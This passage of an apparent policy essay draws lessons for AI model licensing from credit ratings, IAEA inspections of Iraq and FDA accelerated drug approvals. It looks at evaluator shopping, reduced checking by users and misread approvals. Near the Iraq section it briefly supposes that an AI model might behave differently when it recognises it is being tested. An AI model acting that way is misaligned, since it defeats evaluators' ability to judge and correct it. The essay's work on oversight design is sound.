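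These accounts are plausible but self-serving, since a manager who has lost a fortune would rather say they trusted a respected agency than say they ignored a warning. Some banks' behaviour is harder to dismiss. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS created many of the CDOs, kept a lot of the top slices and suffered some of the largest losses. They knew more about these products than their customers did, yet according to the commission, their senior executives apparently did not accept or perhaps even understand the risks. The low capital requirement also encouraged them to keep the slices, but it would hardly have justified risking ruin.

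Other parties' checks on mortgage securities also disappeared. In the 1990s, bond insurers often guaranteed these securities against losses after analysing the deals. Later securities were split into many slices, and the lower slices protected the upper ones in place of the guarantees. CDO managers became the main buyers of the lower slices, and according to Mark Adelson, an analyst at the time, most of these managers were not mortgage professionals. The ratings made it easier to sell a security that no specialist buyer had examined, though they did not cause all of these changes.

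Prices provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Buyers who doubt a security's rating should demand a higher return than they would from others with the same rating. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* found that during the boom of 2004 to 2006, mortgage securities from large issuers paid more than equally rated ones from small issuers, and later fell further in price. Large issuers brought the agencies the most business, so it seems that some investors rightly suspected the agencies of favouring these issuers.

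Fabozzi, Nawas and Vink (2017) tested whether investors in Europe suspected issuers of hiding unfavourable ratings. If they did, they should have demanded a higher return on securities with fewer than three ratings. On AAA mortgage securities issued before 2007, investors instead demanded a higher return when there were more ratings. They were evidently looking at something besides the grade, but there is no sign in the study that they were guarding against hidden ratings.

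The discounts were also too small. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008) compared many of these securities to catastrophe bonds, because they would default only in severe economic conditions, when investors could least afford a loss. Many investors looked only at the chance of default and accepted far less compensation than similar risks paid elsewhere. A rating estimated how likely a loss was, but buyers also needed to know the economic conditions in which it would occur.

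The ratings were informative. In *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (2010), Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery found that the agencies gave high ratings to a smaller share of a deal when its mortgages were riskier. But the agencies' standards declined between the start of 2005 and the middle of 2007, as the market peaked. Investors who trusted AAA ratings because of past experience were therefore relying on a grade that had become easier to get.

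None of these studies shows how carefully the same investors would have checked without ratings. Some would probably have stayed out of the market, and others might have trusted the banks instead. The evidence supports only the conclusion that professional buyers with their own money at stake often checked too little when a respected grade was available, even though some partly doubted it.

### The issuer chose the agency and paid it

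Investors had once paid the rating agencies, but by the boom the banks that issued securities paid instead, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. The three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products, according to a statement by Senator Carl Levin published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Moody's had the highest profit margin of any company in the S&P 500 for five years in a row, according to remarks at a 2008 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives.

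Moody's managers deliberately changed the company's culture so that analysis would never endanger its market share or revenue, according to testimony to the commission reproduced in New Economic Perspectives' *Moody's Business* (2010). Levin's investigators found that Moody's and S&P had ignored their own internal warnings about the mortgage market (Insurance Journal, 2011). Moody's later agreed to pay nearly $864 million to settle federal and state claims over its ratings (Department of Justice, *Justice Department and State Partners Secure Nearly $864 Million Settlement With Moody's*).

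Letting developers choose their assessor can do harm even if every assessor is honest. Suppose three private evaluators test AI models for a licensing body, and each independently misses 40% of dangerous models. If a developer needs only one pass and may try all three, the chance that a dangerous model fails every test is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the miss rate is 78%. Licensing then does net harm once lost vigilance adds about 28% to the harm from each dangerous model that passes. If the developer gets only one attempt, that threshold is 150%. This is the reverse of the case in which three national regulators must all approve a model.

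A licensing body could prevent this by choosing the evaluator and requiring developers to disclose every earlier test. Developers could still pay for the evaluation through a fee to the licensing body. Evaluators would then have much less reason to please developers, although one that hoped to sell a developer other services might still be tempted.

### Removing ratings from the rules

In 2010 Congress tried to make investors judge credit risk for themselves. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the crisis, told federal agencies to replace every reference to credit ratings in their regulations with another standard of creditworthiness, according to Mollengarden's *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self-Reliance*. Agencies most often substituted a definition of a creditworthy security. A firm had to decide for itself whether a security met the definition,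 and its regulator could reject the firm's explanation. JD Supra notes that firms could still use ratings if they justified doing so. For some purposes, bank regulators gave firms a model to use instead.

Reliance on ratings hardly fell, at least among bond funds. ProMarket reported that 46% of American fund mandates, the rules for what a fund's manager buys, referred explicitly to ratings in 2010 and 48% did in 2017. The share that referred to them indirectly, with terms such as "high yield", rose from 75% to 78%. *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income* reports that the share of European funds using ratings rose from 46.8% in 2012 to 65.8% in 2021. An earlier version of that study, by Baghai, Becker and Pitschner, put the American share at 94% by 2020. The American percentages differ because they count different kinds of use.

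Baghai and his co-authors think the likely reason is that investors lack a practical alternative. Someone who hands money to a fund manager needs a simple way to limit the risks the manager can take, and ratings provide one. Mentioning a rating in a mandate is also much milder reliance than buying a CDO without looking inside it, since the manager can respect the limit and still investigate. But the reform did little to change who paid the agencies. It also shows that repealing a legal reason to use a grade may leave most of the use in place. Keeping an AI licence out of other rules from the start, such as those on public procurement or hospital insurance, would probably be easier than removing it once thousands of organisations depended on it.

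### What companies might stop checking

A company that deploys a licensed AI model could still test it on the company's own work before relying on it, limit the data and tools it can reach, have staff review important actions, and check the logs for problems. These checks cost money, and most slow people down. Once an international body has approved the model, a manager who wants to keep paying for them may have to explain why the official examination was not enough.

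A hospital that dropped its own checks could be making a worse mistake than the buyer of a mortgage security did. A rating agency and an investor could in principle study the same loans, but a licensing body cannot study a particular hospital's records, software and staff, which may differ from anything in the tests. The hospital also has less incentive to check than the investors did, because its patients would bear much of the harm. A sceptical investor could ask for a higher return to make up for the risk, but a discount on the software would not protect the hospital's patients.

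Some reliance on a licence is sensible, since a small clinic cannot audit a model's alignment. It can still check whether the model makes dangerous mistakes in its own appointment system, and the licence could state which checks the clinic has to keep. A regulator could also ask larger companies to explain why a licensed model suits their use, much as American financial regulators now ask banks to justify relying on a credit rating. However, companies may come to treat the explanation as a formality.

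There is little direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 on whether companies check AI models less because a vendor has vouched for them. The closest example is a single case, in which the UK AI Security Institute left out a precaution partly because developers had trained their models to behave. A proper study would follow the same companies before and after an approval, and record how often they tested the model, what access they gave it and how much of its work they reviewed. Until someone does this, the history of credit ratings gives a licensing body reason to expect that companies will check less, but no way to estimate how much less.

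### One model in many companies

Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI model that has a 5% chance of containing a serious hidden flaw. If every hospital uses a different model and the flaws are independent, about five hospitals will have a flawed one. The chance that 20 or more do is about one in 10 million, as with the twentieth slice of the mortgage pool. If all 100 use the same model, there is a 95% chance that none has the flaw and a 5% chance that all do. The average number of affected hospitals is five in both cases, but if all the hospitals fail in the same week, no neighbouring hospital can take their patients.

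A licence could make this concentration worse by steering cautious buyers towards the few models that have one. Buying from a second developer would help less than it appears, because developers use similar training methods and their models may share faults, as Mythos 5 and five other models did in the UK institute's tests. A company that uses one model to check another's work should therefore test whether both models make the same mistakes, as a bank holding two mortgage securities needed to know whether both depended on rising house prices.

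Widespread reliance also makes an approval hard to withdraw. The commission found that the downgrades of 2007 and 2008 caused havoc, partly because so many institutions held the same securities and had rules tied to the ratings. A body that suspended a widely used AI model could similarly disrupt thousands of companies on the same day, so it might hesitate even when it had good grounds to act. The decision would be easier if the companies that depended most on the model had to keep a tested way of working without it.

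## Nuclear inspections in Iraq before 1991: a narrow finding read as a clean bill

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a closer parallel to an international licensing body for AI models than the rating agencies, which were private companies, or the FAA, which belongs to one country, because it answers to its member states and sends inspectors to their territory. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept the IAEA's safeguards. These are the records, inspections, cameras and seals the Agency uses to try to detect whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Iraq had belonged to the treaty since 1969 and had a clean inspection record while it was secretly trying to build a bomb.

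### What the inspectors checked

Inspectors visited Iraq twice a year. According to the Agency's magazine, the IAEA Bulletin (1992), they saw only the facilities Iraq had declared at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad. These were mainly two research reactors, a small laboratory for making fuel and a store. Together they occupied little more than a quarter of the site. The Agency could see that Iraq was doing other work there, but it did not know what.

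The inspectors checked that the nuclear material Iraq had listed was still there. They would probably have noticed at the next visit if Iraq had removed a large amount of uranium from the store, but their count would still have matched the list if Iraq had obtained uranium elsewhere and never listed it.

The Agency had the legal authority to do more. Iraq had signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) explains that such an agreement gives the Agency authority to verify that a country's declaration is complete as well as correct, but only limited tools for doing so. In Iraq, the inspectors checked whether the declaration was correct and largely assumed it was complete.

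The Agency's annual conclusions in those years were as narrow as its inspections. The Agency reported, for all inspected countries together, that it had found no sign of anyone diverting a significant amount of safeguarded material. This was probably true of Iraq, but the finding did not cover any material that Iraq had kept from the inspectors.

Such a finding reveals little about secret programmes. Suppose 5 of 100 inspected countries have one, and all five keep it away from their declared material. Every country passes, so a country that has passed is still 5% likely to have a secret programme, and counting the declared material more often or more carefully would not change this. If the inspectors could also search elsewhere and caught three of the five, 2 of the remaining 97 countries, or about 2%, would have a secret programme.

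### From a stocktaking to a character reference

In August 1990, shortly after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, Jon Jennekens, publicly described Iraq's cooperation with the Agency as exemplary. It may well have been exemplary at the declared facilities. But people worried about an Iraqi bomb could easily take his praise as a judgement of Iraq's intentions, about which inspectors had learned almost nothing. The certifier's own official helped to turn a narrow finding into a broad one, and careful wording in an annual report could not prevent that.

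It is hard to tell how much such statements influenced anyone else's judgement. Some people were plainly not reassured. Israel had bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, and the press had speculated for years about secret work there. A government that wanted to keep trading with Iraq could cite the clean record, but it might have kept trading without one. After the war, governments could see how little the record had meant. In a 1991 IAEA document, Britain said Iraq had extensively pursued a military nuclear programme over a considerable period, in clear breach of its safeguards agreement.

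### What the inspectors found after the war

Iraq's defeat in 1991 gave the IAEA powers that no safeguards agreement had provided. The UN Security Council required Iraq to give up any means of making nuclear weapons, and on 15 April the Agency's director general set up a special team to carry out the inspections, according to the IAEA.

At first, Iraq listed only the nuclear material it had already declared under safeguards, in a submission on 27 April, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It left out much larger amounts that it had secretly acquired or produced. It named 23 buildings at Tuwaitha, but none of the plants it had built elsewhere specifically for the weapons programme, such as those at Tarmiya and Al Atheer.

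This time the inspectors could look beyond Iraq's list. According to a United Nations report on the first two inspections, their aims included testing whether Iraq's declarations were complete and visiting undeclared sites that had aroused suspicion. The second team tracked down equipment that used large magnets to enrich uranium. Iraq had hidden it in military camps and repeatedly refused the inspectors entry. While guards kept them waiting at the front gate of one camp, a convoy tried to leave by the back. The inspectors photographed it, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

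Some of the secret work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the site inspectors had visited twice a year. The full picture took many years and many reassessments to emerge, according to exportcontrols.info. In 1995 Iraq admitted that after invading Kuwait it had also planned to quickly make a single weapon with the enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel. The war stopped the plan. If Iraq had carried it out, the last finding about its declared material could have become false within months, before the inspectors returned.

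### What the intelligence services missed

The Agency's defenders can reply that nobody else knew much either. The IAEA Bulletin reported in 1992 that there had been no hard information about secret activities, and that national governments held what little else was known. Intelligence services had satellites and informants and did not need Iraq's permission to look, but they still missed most of the programme. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing began in January 1991, and inspectors eventually found more than 20.

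This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the Agency should have found the whole programme by itself, but it does little to justify the praise for Iraq's cooperation, because widespread ignorance was a reason not to reassure anyone.

The Agency may also have had more evidence available than it realised. An article that the IAEA published in 2004 argued that it would have known more about Iraq's intentions if it had combined a fuller declaration with information from other states and the "quite numerous open sources in the late 1980s". That is more self-critical than the 1992 account, though it was written with hindsight about which clues had mattered. Before the war, the Agency did not usually look for such clues, because it saw its job as checking what countries had declared.

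### The Additional Protocol

Iraq was the main reason for reform, but not the only one. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, also names South Africa, which revealed that it had built and dismantled a secret arsenal, and North Korea, which did not account properly for its nuclear activities. In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard agreement that a country can add to its existing safeguards agreement. A country that adopts it must disclose much more about its nuclear work and let inspectors into more places, including any building on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice.

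According to the 2004 article, inspectors with these powers would have prevented most of the secret work in the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is plausible, because they could have asked to see the buildings next door. It is less clear whether they would have found the plants elsewhere, since inspectors cannot ask to enter a place they don't know about. To learn of such places, they need tips, trade records or satellite images. The Agency now looks for such evidence routinely. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and collected nearly 1,000 samples.

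Iran provides some evidence that wider access works, though slowly. The IAEA used this access to visit three places that Iran had never declared, and found uranium particles there even though Iran had tried to clean the sites. In June 2025 the IAEA's director general announced its conclusion that all three had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The inspectors found the particles many years after that work had ended.

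The protocol is also voluntary. At the end of 2023, 136 countries had it in force alongside a comprehensive agreement, while 45 had only the comprehensive agreement, as Iraq did in 1990.

### "All" and "declared"

The Agency now words its annual conclusions according to what it could check. For some countries it concludes that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", which it calls the broader conclusion, and for others only that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". A country can receive the broader conclusion only if it has an Additional Protocol and the Agency has finished evaluating the country as a whole.

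The table gives the number of countries in each group, using figures from the IAEA and, for the last entry, Nuclear Engineering International.

| Conclusion about nuclear material | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it remained in peaceful activities | 74 | 75 |
| Declared material did; Additional Protocol in force, wider evaluation unfinished | 62 | 61 |
| Declared material did; no Additional Protocol | 45 | 31 |

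For 2025, the Agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 countries and was still evaluating 63 others that had the protocol, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

The last row of the table shrank because the Agency stopped drawing conclusions it could not support. Countries with little or no nuclear activity can sign a simplified agreement, and the original version suspended their duty to report all their nuclear material and the Agency's right to verify it. The board replaced that version in 2005, but some countries kept it. Although the risk in these countries was probably small, the Agency kept concluding through 2023 that their declared material remained in peaceful use, without the right to check. It then announced that it could no longer draw that conclusion.

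The lower grade does not imply wrongdoing. Iraq, which now has an Additional Protocol, was in the second row in 2023. Ukraine cannot get the broader conclusion because conditions outside its control keep inspectors from some of its material. But the lower grade also provides little reassurance. In the same statement for 2023, the IAEA concluded that declared material in Iran remained in peaceful activities, but said it could not give assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful. Readers in 1990 would have benefited from a similar warning about Iraq.

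Even the broader conclusion means only that the Agency searched widely and found no sign of a secret programme, which is weaker than proof that none exists. Governments still advertise it. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) describes how the United Arab Emirates celebrated its fourth in a row in November 2026. The head of the country's nuclear regulator said it "demonstrates the strength of the UAE's regulatory framework", but the Agency had looked for diverted and undeclared material, which doesn't measure how good the regulator is.

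After reaching the broader conclusion, the Agency can adjust how often and how intensively it inspects a country's declared facilities, which usually means fewer inspections. It did this in 70 countries during 2023. This is a sensible use of scarce inspectors if the conclusion is right, but if it is wrong, the Agency is watching less closely in a country that is hiding something and has to rely on the yearly re-evaluation to discover the mistake.

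### Political pressure and refused access

The failure in Iraq damaged the Agency's credibility long after it had improved its methods. Inspectors left Iraq in 1998, and for the next four years the Agency could only check once a year that the material it had sealed was still there, according to a 2003 document reproduced by the Acronym Institute. When they returned in late 2002, they found no sign that Iraq had revived its weapons programme. In March 2003, days before the United States invaded, US Vice President Dick Cheney said he thought the Agency's director general was wrong, and pointed to its record of missing what Iraq was doing.

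The Agency was right that Iraq had no nuclear programme after 1991. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported later that year that an Iraqi official working under the occupation had given an account consistent with this finding. The American government had other reasons for going to war, but the earlier mistake gave it an easy argument for dismissing inspectors who, unlike their predecessors, had searched well beyond the declared sites.

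A government can also keep inspectors out. In 2023 Iran barred several of the Agency's experienced inspectors. On 12 June 2025 the board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, and the next day Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites. A year later, the Agency still could not verify the material Iran had previously declared, including a large amount of highly enriched uranium. So it could not draw even the narrow kind of conclusion it had once drawn about Iraq.

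The board again demanded access in June 2026, with 21 countries voting in favour, three against and ten abstaining, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that by November Iran was still keeping inspectors out of one enrichment plant and had not shown them its design. Iran said talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

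The Agency has been exact about what it does not know in Iran, which has prevented the kind of false assurance it gave about Iraq but has not secured access for its inspectors. The Agency can report a refusal to its board and the Security Council, but only governments can put enough pressure on Iran, or offer it enough, to get it to grant access.

### Two grades for an AI licence

An AI licensing body could make a similar distinction by issuing two grades. The lower grade would cover only the model and the test results the developer submitted. The higher grade would also cover what the developer might have left out, such as unfavourable results, other versions of the model and uses inside the company. Only developers that opened their internal records and let staff talk to examiners in private would receive the higher grade. The Emirates' pride in the broader conclusion suggests that applicants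 might grant more access in return for a better grade, and that some would then advertise it as proof of more than it covered.

A hospital or a court could easily overlook a single word such as "declared", so the lower grade should include a plain statement that the body did not look for undisclosed models or tests. The body should also promise in advance to publish its findings in full. Australia's delegate to the IAEA had to ask in June 2026 for the safeguards statement for 2025 to be made public, according to the Australian Embassy, Vienna's *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

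Wording is easier to fix than access, because a licensing body can decide by itself to state what it has not seen. To see more, it would need the right to enter data centres and read internal records, and governments willing to act when a developer or another government refused. Recent calls for an international AI body leave most of this unspecified.

Nuclear material is also easier to inspect than an AI model. Inspectors measure its quantity and work from an estimate of how much might be enough for a bomb. Alignment has no such unit, so even a finding limited to the submitted model would be less certain than a count of declared uranium. Removing uranium from a store leaves a shortfall in the accounts. Seals and stocktaking would do much less to reveal a hidden copy of a model, because someone can copy the weights without removing the original.

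In Iraq, the state hid nuclear work from inspectors, whereas an AI model might itself behave differently if it recognized that it was being tested. Wider access would help a licensing body catch a developer concealing bad results. It would help less if the developer had not discovered the model's bad tendencies either, because the records might contain no evidence of them. Even the higher grade would need a warning about this limit.

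## Drugs approved on provisional evidence and how patients read the approval

A warning on a licence helps only if people notice and understand it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from medicine. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, has approved some drugs before anyone knew whether they helped patients, and researchers later counted how many did. Other researchers have tested what patients and doctors think FDA approval means.

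### A stand-in for benefit

A trial that measures whether a drug helps patients live longer can take many years. For serious conditions that lack good treatments, the FDA can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory or imaging measure that stands in for patients feeling better or living longer. For a cancer drug, this is often tumour shrinkage on a scan. The surrogate must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, and the company must run a confirmatory trial to test for that benefit. If the trial fails, the FDA may withdraw its approval.

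A surrogate can be informative and still let through many drugs that don't work, just as an imperfect test can pass many dangerous AI models. The confirmatory trials should eventually separate the drugs that help from those that don't, but until then they all have the same approval. Cherla, Naci and colleagues (2021) explain in *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* that these drugs formally count as fully approved from the start.

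### The case for not waiting

The FDA introduced accelerated approval during the AIDS epidemic, when many patients would have died before a conventional trial ended. It approved several HIV drugs based on blood tests, such as counts of the immune cells that the virus destroys. From the mid-1990s, combinations of HIV drugs greatly reduced deaths, and some patients survived because they did not have to wait. Researchers also found that the amount of virus in the blood predicted how patients would fare, which justified using it as a surrogate measure.

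Some cancer patients have benefited in the same way. Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, brought large gains in survival. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied 90 indications (uses of a drug for a particular disease) that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020. About 178,700 people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over, took the drugs before the FDA reached a final decision or the study period ended. Using survival results from clinical trials, the researchers estimated that early access gave these patients about 76,000 extra years of life.

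Patients gained an average of about five months of life each, but the gains were very uneven, with three approvals accounting for 68% of them. More than half of the patients took drugs for indications that had shown no survival benefit, and 17% took them for indications that companies or the FDA later withdrew. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

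These figures depend on a model that extrapolated the trial results over time and used one insurer's records to estimate which patients took each drug and for what condition. When a prescription could have been for several conditions, the researchers assigned it to one with a survival benefit, which probably makes the pathway look better than it was. Even so, a regulator that insisted on waiting would have avoided the costs of most of the drugs but given up the large gains from a few.

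### What the confirmatory trials found

*Assessment of the clinical benefit of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim, 2019) reviewed 93 cancer indications that had received accelerated approval between December 1992 and May 2017. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival for 19 of them, improvement in a different surrogate for 20, and improvement in the same surrogate for 19. A second trial with the same surrogate can show that the first result was not due to chance without showing that shrinking a tumour helps the patient.

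In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) identified 129 indications granted accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023. They followed up the 46 that were more than five years old, to allow time for trials to report. The FDA had converted 29 of these to regular approval, 10 were off the market, and 7 were still undecided after a median of 6.3 years. Trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46, so at least nine indications gained regular approval without either benefit being shown. A drug may have a benefit that its trial was too small or too short to detect, but a patient would have been wrong to assume that regular approval meant a benefit had been shown.

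Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdraw a drug fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. But the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6, so patients waited longer to learn that a drug worked.

England's National Health Service decides for itself which drugs to fund rather than relying on FDA approval. Cherla and colleagues found that 42 of the 93 indications in the 1992–2017 group were not routinely available there. The health service considers price as well as evidence, so it may not have judged the drugs ineffective for all 42 uses. Still, its example shows that a large buyer can treat another body's approval as a reason to begin its own assessment, which few buyers of AAA securities did.

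### Makena: twelve years on the market

Makena is a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in February 2011 for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth too early. The approval relied on a trial of 463 women, in which those who received the drug were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The trial was not designed to measure whether the babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second trial to find out.

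The results came in 2019, three years late. *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) gives the main figures for the 1,708 women in nine countries.

| Outcome | Makena | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Birth before 35 weeks | 11.0% | 11.5% |
| Birth before 37 weeks | 23.1% | 21.9% |
| Newborn died or had a serious complication | 5.4% | 5.2% |

The second trial found no effect on babies' health or on the timing of births, so it cast doubt on both the drug's benefit and the earlier result that had justified the approval. If the drug had delayed births without making babies healthier, the surrogate would have been a poor guide to benefit.

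The FDA still took four more years to withdraw Makena. In October 2019 its advisers agreed unanimously that the trial had not confirmed a benefit to newborns, but voted only 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing. The FDA agreed in August 2021 and held the hearing in October 2022, when a new panel of advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market. The FDA withdrew its approval on 6 April 2023 (FDA, 2023).

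### Why withdrawal took so long

Two-thirds of Makena's time on the market had passed before anyone knew the trial's result, and the approval itself contributed to that delay. FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) says the trial took nearly a decade and that it was hard to enrol American women once the drug was on sale. Joining the trial meant risking a placebo when a woman could ask her doctor for Makena instead.

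The manufacturer then had a right to a hearing and could keep selling the drug until the process ended. *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes more than a year of preparation for the hearing, including disputes over documents. Several companies had also owned the drug in turn, and the last, Covis, took over in the middle of the dispute.

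Covis had a serious argument for keeping Makena available to women at high risk while it ran another trial, because the second trial took place mostly outside the United States and enrolled women at lower risk than those in the first. But Covis had identified the high-risk group using results from only 87 of the 1,708 women in the second trial, and the FDA's analyses found no group that clearly benefited in either trial. Witten agreed with the FDA that results from 87 women could suggest a hypothesis but not confirm it.

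Doctors also had no other approved drug to offer, and some medical and patient organisations wanted to keep Makena. Several speakers worried about Black women in particular, who have a higher rate of premature birth. Dr Ellenberg, one of the advisers, replied that "nobody needs a drug that doesn't work". Makena required up to 20 injections, carried a risk of blood clots, and may have discouraged research into better treatments.

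Some doctors cut back on the treatment before the FDA acted. Witten reports that, by the company's figure, use fell by 45% after the second trial was published. Publishing the evidence seems to have had a large effect even though the approval had not changed. But more than half of the use continued, and women who received Makena in those years were still taking an FDA-approved drug.

### What the 2022 law changed

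Congress amended the accelerated approval pathway in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, and companies must report on the trial's progress every six months. The FDA also has a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug if the trial fails or runs late, but this procedure did not apply to cases that had already begun, such as Makena's.

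Experts disagree about how much this would have helped. Joseph Ross, a professor of medicine at Yale, told Craven that the changes made a repeat of the long delays less likely. Daniel Aaron, a legal scholar, was more doubtful because the FDA could still accept weak evidence when patients badly needed a treatment, and the new withdrawal procedures were lengthy.

The power to require that confirmatory trials start early is probably the more valuable change, because most of Makena's time on the market passed before the trial's results came out. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that companies completed confirmatory trials faster if they had started them before accelerated approval. Companies may start early mainly with their most promising drugs, so some of this difference might have appeared anyway. But an early start could also help recruitment,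 because a woman who joins a trial before approval cannot yet get the drug from her doctor.

### What patients take approval to mean

In 2011, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin published a randomised trial of how Americans understood FDA approval. According to Henry (2011), in *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions*, 39% of about 3,000 people believed the FDA approved only "extremely effective" drugs. A quarter believed it approved only drugs without serious side effects.

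The participants then chose between two cholesterol drugs. One had reduced heart attacks, while the other had only lowered cholesterol, a surrogate. Without an explanation, 59% chose the drug that reduced heart attacks. When the researchers explained that improving a surrogate does not always benefit patients, 71% did. In a similar choice between a new heartburn drug and an older one, explaining that safety problems take time to emerge raised the share choosing the older drug from 34% to 53%. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* quotes the researchers' conclusion that neutral explanations worked as well as those that also told people what to ask for.

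These are large effects for a few sentences of explanation, but 29% of people given the explanation still chose the less proven cholesterol drug, compared with 41% of those not given it. In both experiments, the explanation reduced the number choosing the less proven drug by only about 30%.

A newer experiment concerned the kind of drug that accelerated approval is for. In *Communication of information about new cancer drugs* (May 2025), Cherla asked 1,105 American adults to imagine being a woman with advanced lung cancer whose doctor offers a newly approved drug. They saw a table of its benefits and risks, said whether they would take it, read a further statement about the evidence, and answered again. One group read that the drug had only been shown to shrink tumours, and that nobody knew whether it helped patients feel better or live longer. Within that group, the share willing to take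 it fell from 67.9% to 53.3%.

Every participant saw some statement, so part of the change in their answers may have come from being asked twice. The illness was also imaginary. Still, more than half would have taken the drug after the warning, a reasonable choice for someone with few alternatives. Regulators therefore have little reason to fear that plain wording would make everyone refuse a provisional product. About 91% of participants thought companies and regulators should always disclose such uncertainties.

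Favourable words can lead people to overestimate a drug and the evidence for it. Since 2012, the FDA has been able to call a drug a "breakthrough therapy" if early clinical evidence suggests a substantial improvement over existing treatments. The label speeds up development and does not mean that the drug has been proven to work. In a randomised trial published in 2015, Krishnamurti and colleagues gave people the same facts about a drug, with or without the word "breakthrough". Those who saw the word were more likely to think that the drug was very effective and that the evidence for it was strong. "Promising" had a similar effect, so a more modest adjective would not have solved the problem.

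### What doctors take it to mean

Many doctors misunderstand drug approvals, as patients do, so patients can't always rely on them to interpret an approval. *Physicians' Knowledge About FDA Approval Standards* (2016), by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, explains that a company may need to show only that its drug is better than a placebo, and sometimes does not need a controlled trial. The researchers contacted 1,148 American physicians, and 60% replied. According to Fierce Biotech's *U.S. docs know scarily little about the FDA process for new drugs*, 73% of those who replied wrongly thought that approval meant a drug was about as effective as other approved drugs.

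Physicians made similar mistakes about the strength of the evidence. Cardiovascular Business' *Survey finds most physicians do not understand FDA approval process* reports that 70% thought the FDA required an effect to be both statistically significant and clinically important. About half thought a drug needed strong evidence, such as a randomised trial, to be called a breakthrough. Specialists did better than general internists, but the survey suggests that professional training does not reliably keep people from reading too much into an approval.

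Drug labels also give doctors less information than the FDA has. *New cancer drug approvals* (Cherla, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) compared the FDA's internal reviews of 52 cancer drugs with the labels the agency approved for physicians. The reviewers had identified 213 uncertainties in the clinical trials and considered about half of them important to the approval decision. The labels mentioned only 48% of the important ones.

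### Certification labels on AI systems

There is much less evidence on how people read approvals of AI systems, and it is mixed. In an early study from 2023, Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about certification labels for AI. The labels increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. But participants judged descriptions of systems, so the study could not show whether they would trust a good system more than a bad one with the same label.

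Later work casts doubt on whether labels have a consistent effect. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) contrasts evidence that labels raise trust with a study by Wischnewski and colleagues that found no increase. One proposed explanation is that labels matter most when a system seems moderately trustworthy, and less when people already trust it a lot or hardly at all. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) gives a slightly different version of the theory, in which labels help below a certain level of trustworthiness and add nothing above it. On either account, a label might do little to raise trust in a well-known model that people already trust.

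Asking people how much they trust a product may also miss changes in their behaviour. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* concerns software that invests a customer's money, and its title raises the possibility that mathematical proof of the software's properties is irrelevant to the trust people report but decisive for how they invest. Similarly, a hospital manager might say that a licence made no difference and still give the licensed model access to more patient records.

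A better experiment would have people work with AI systems of known quality and test whether a label helps them tell good systems from bad ones. Suppose people accept 80% of a good system's answers and 60% of a bad one's, and a label raises both figures by 10 percentage points. The label has increased trust, including in the bad system, but people are no better at telling the two apart. They would be better at telling them apart if the label raised acceptance only for the good system. Researchers could also count how many of the systems' mistakes people caught with and without the label. Scharowski and colleagues' survey does not show whether labels help people tell systems apart, and settling the disagreement over whether labels raise trust would not show it either.

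### Whether plain wording would be enough

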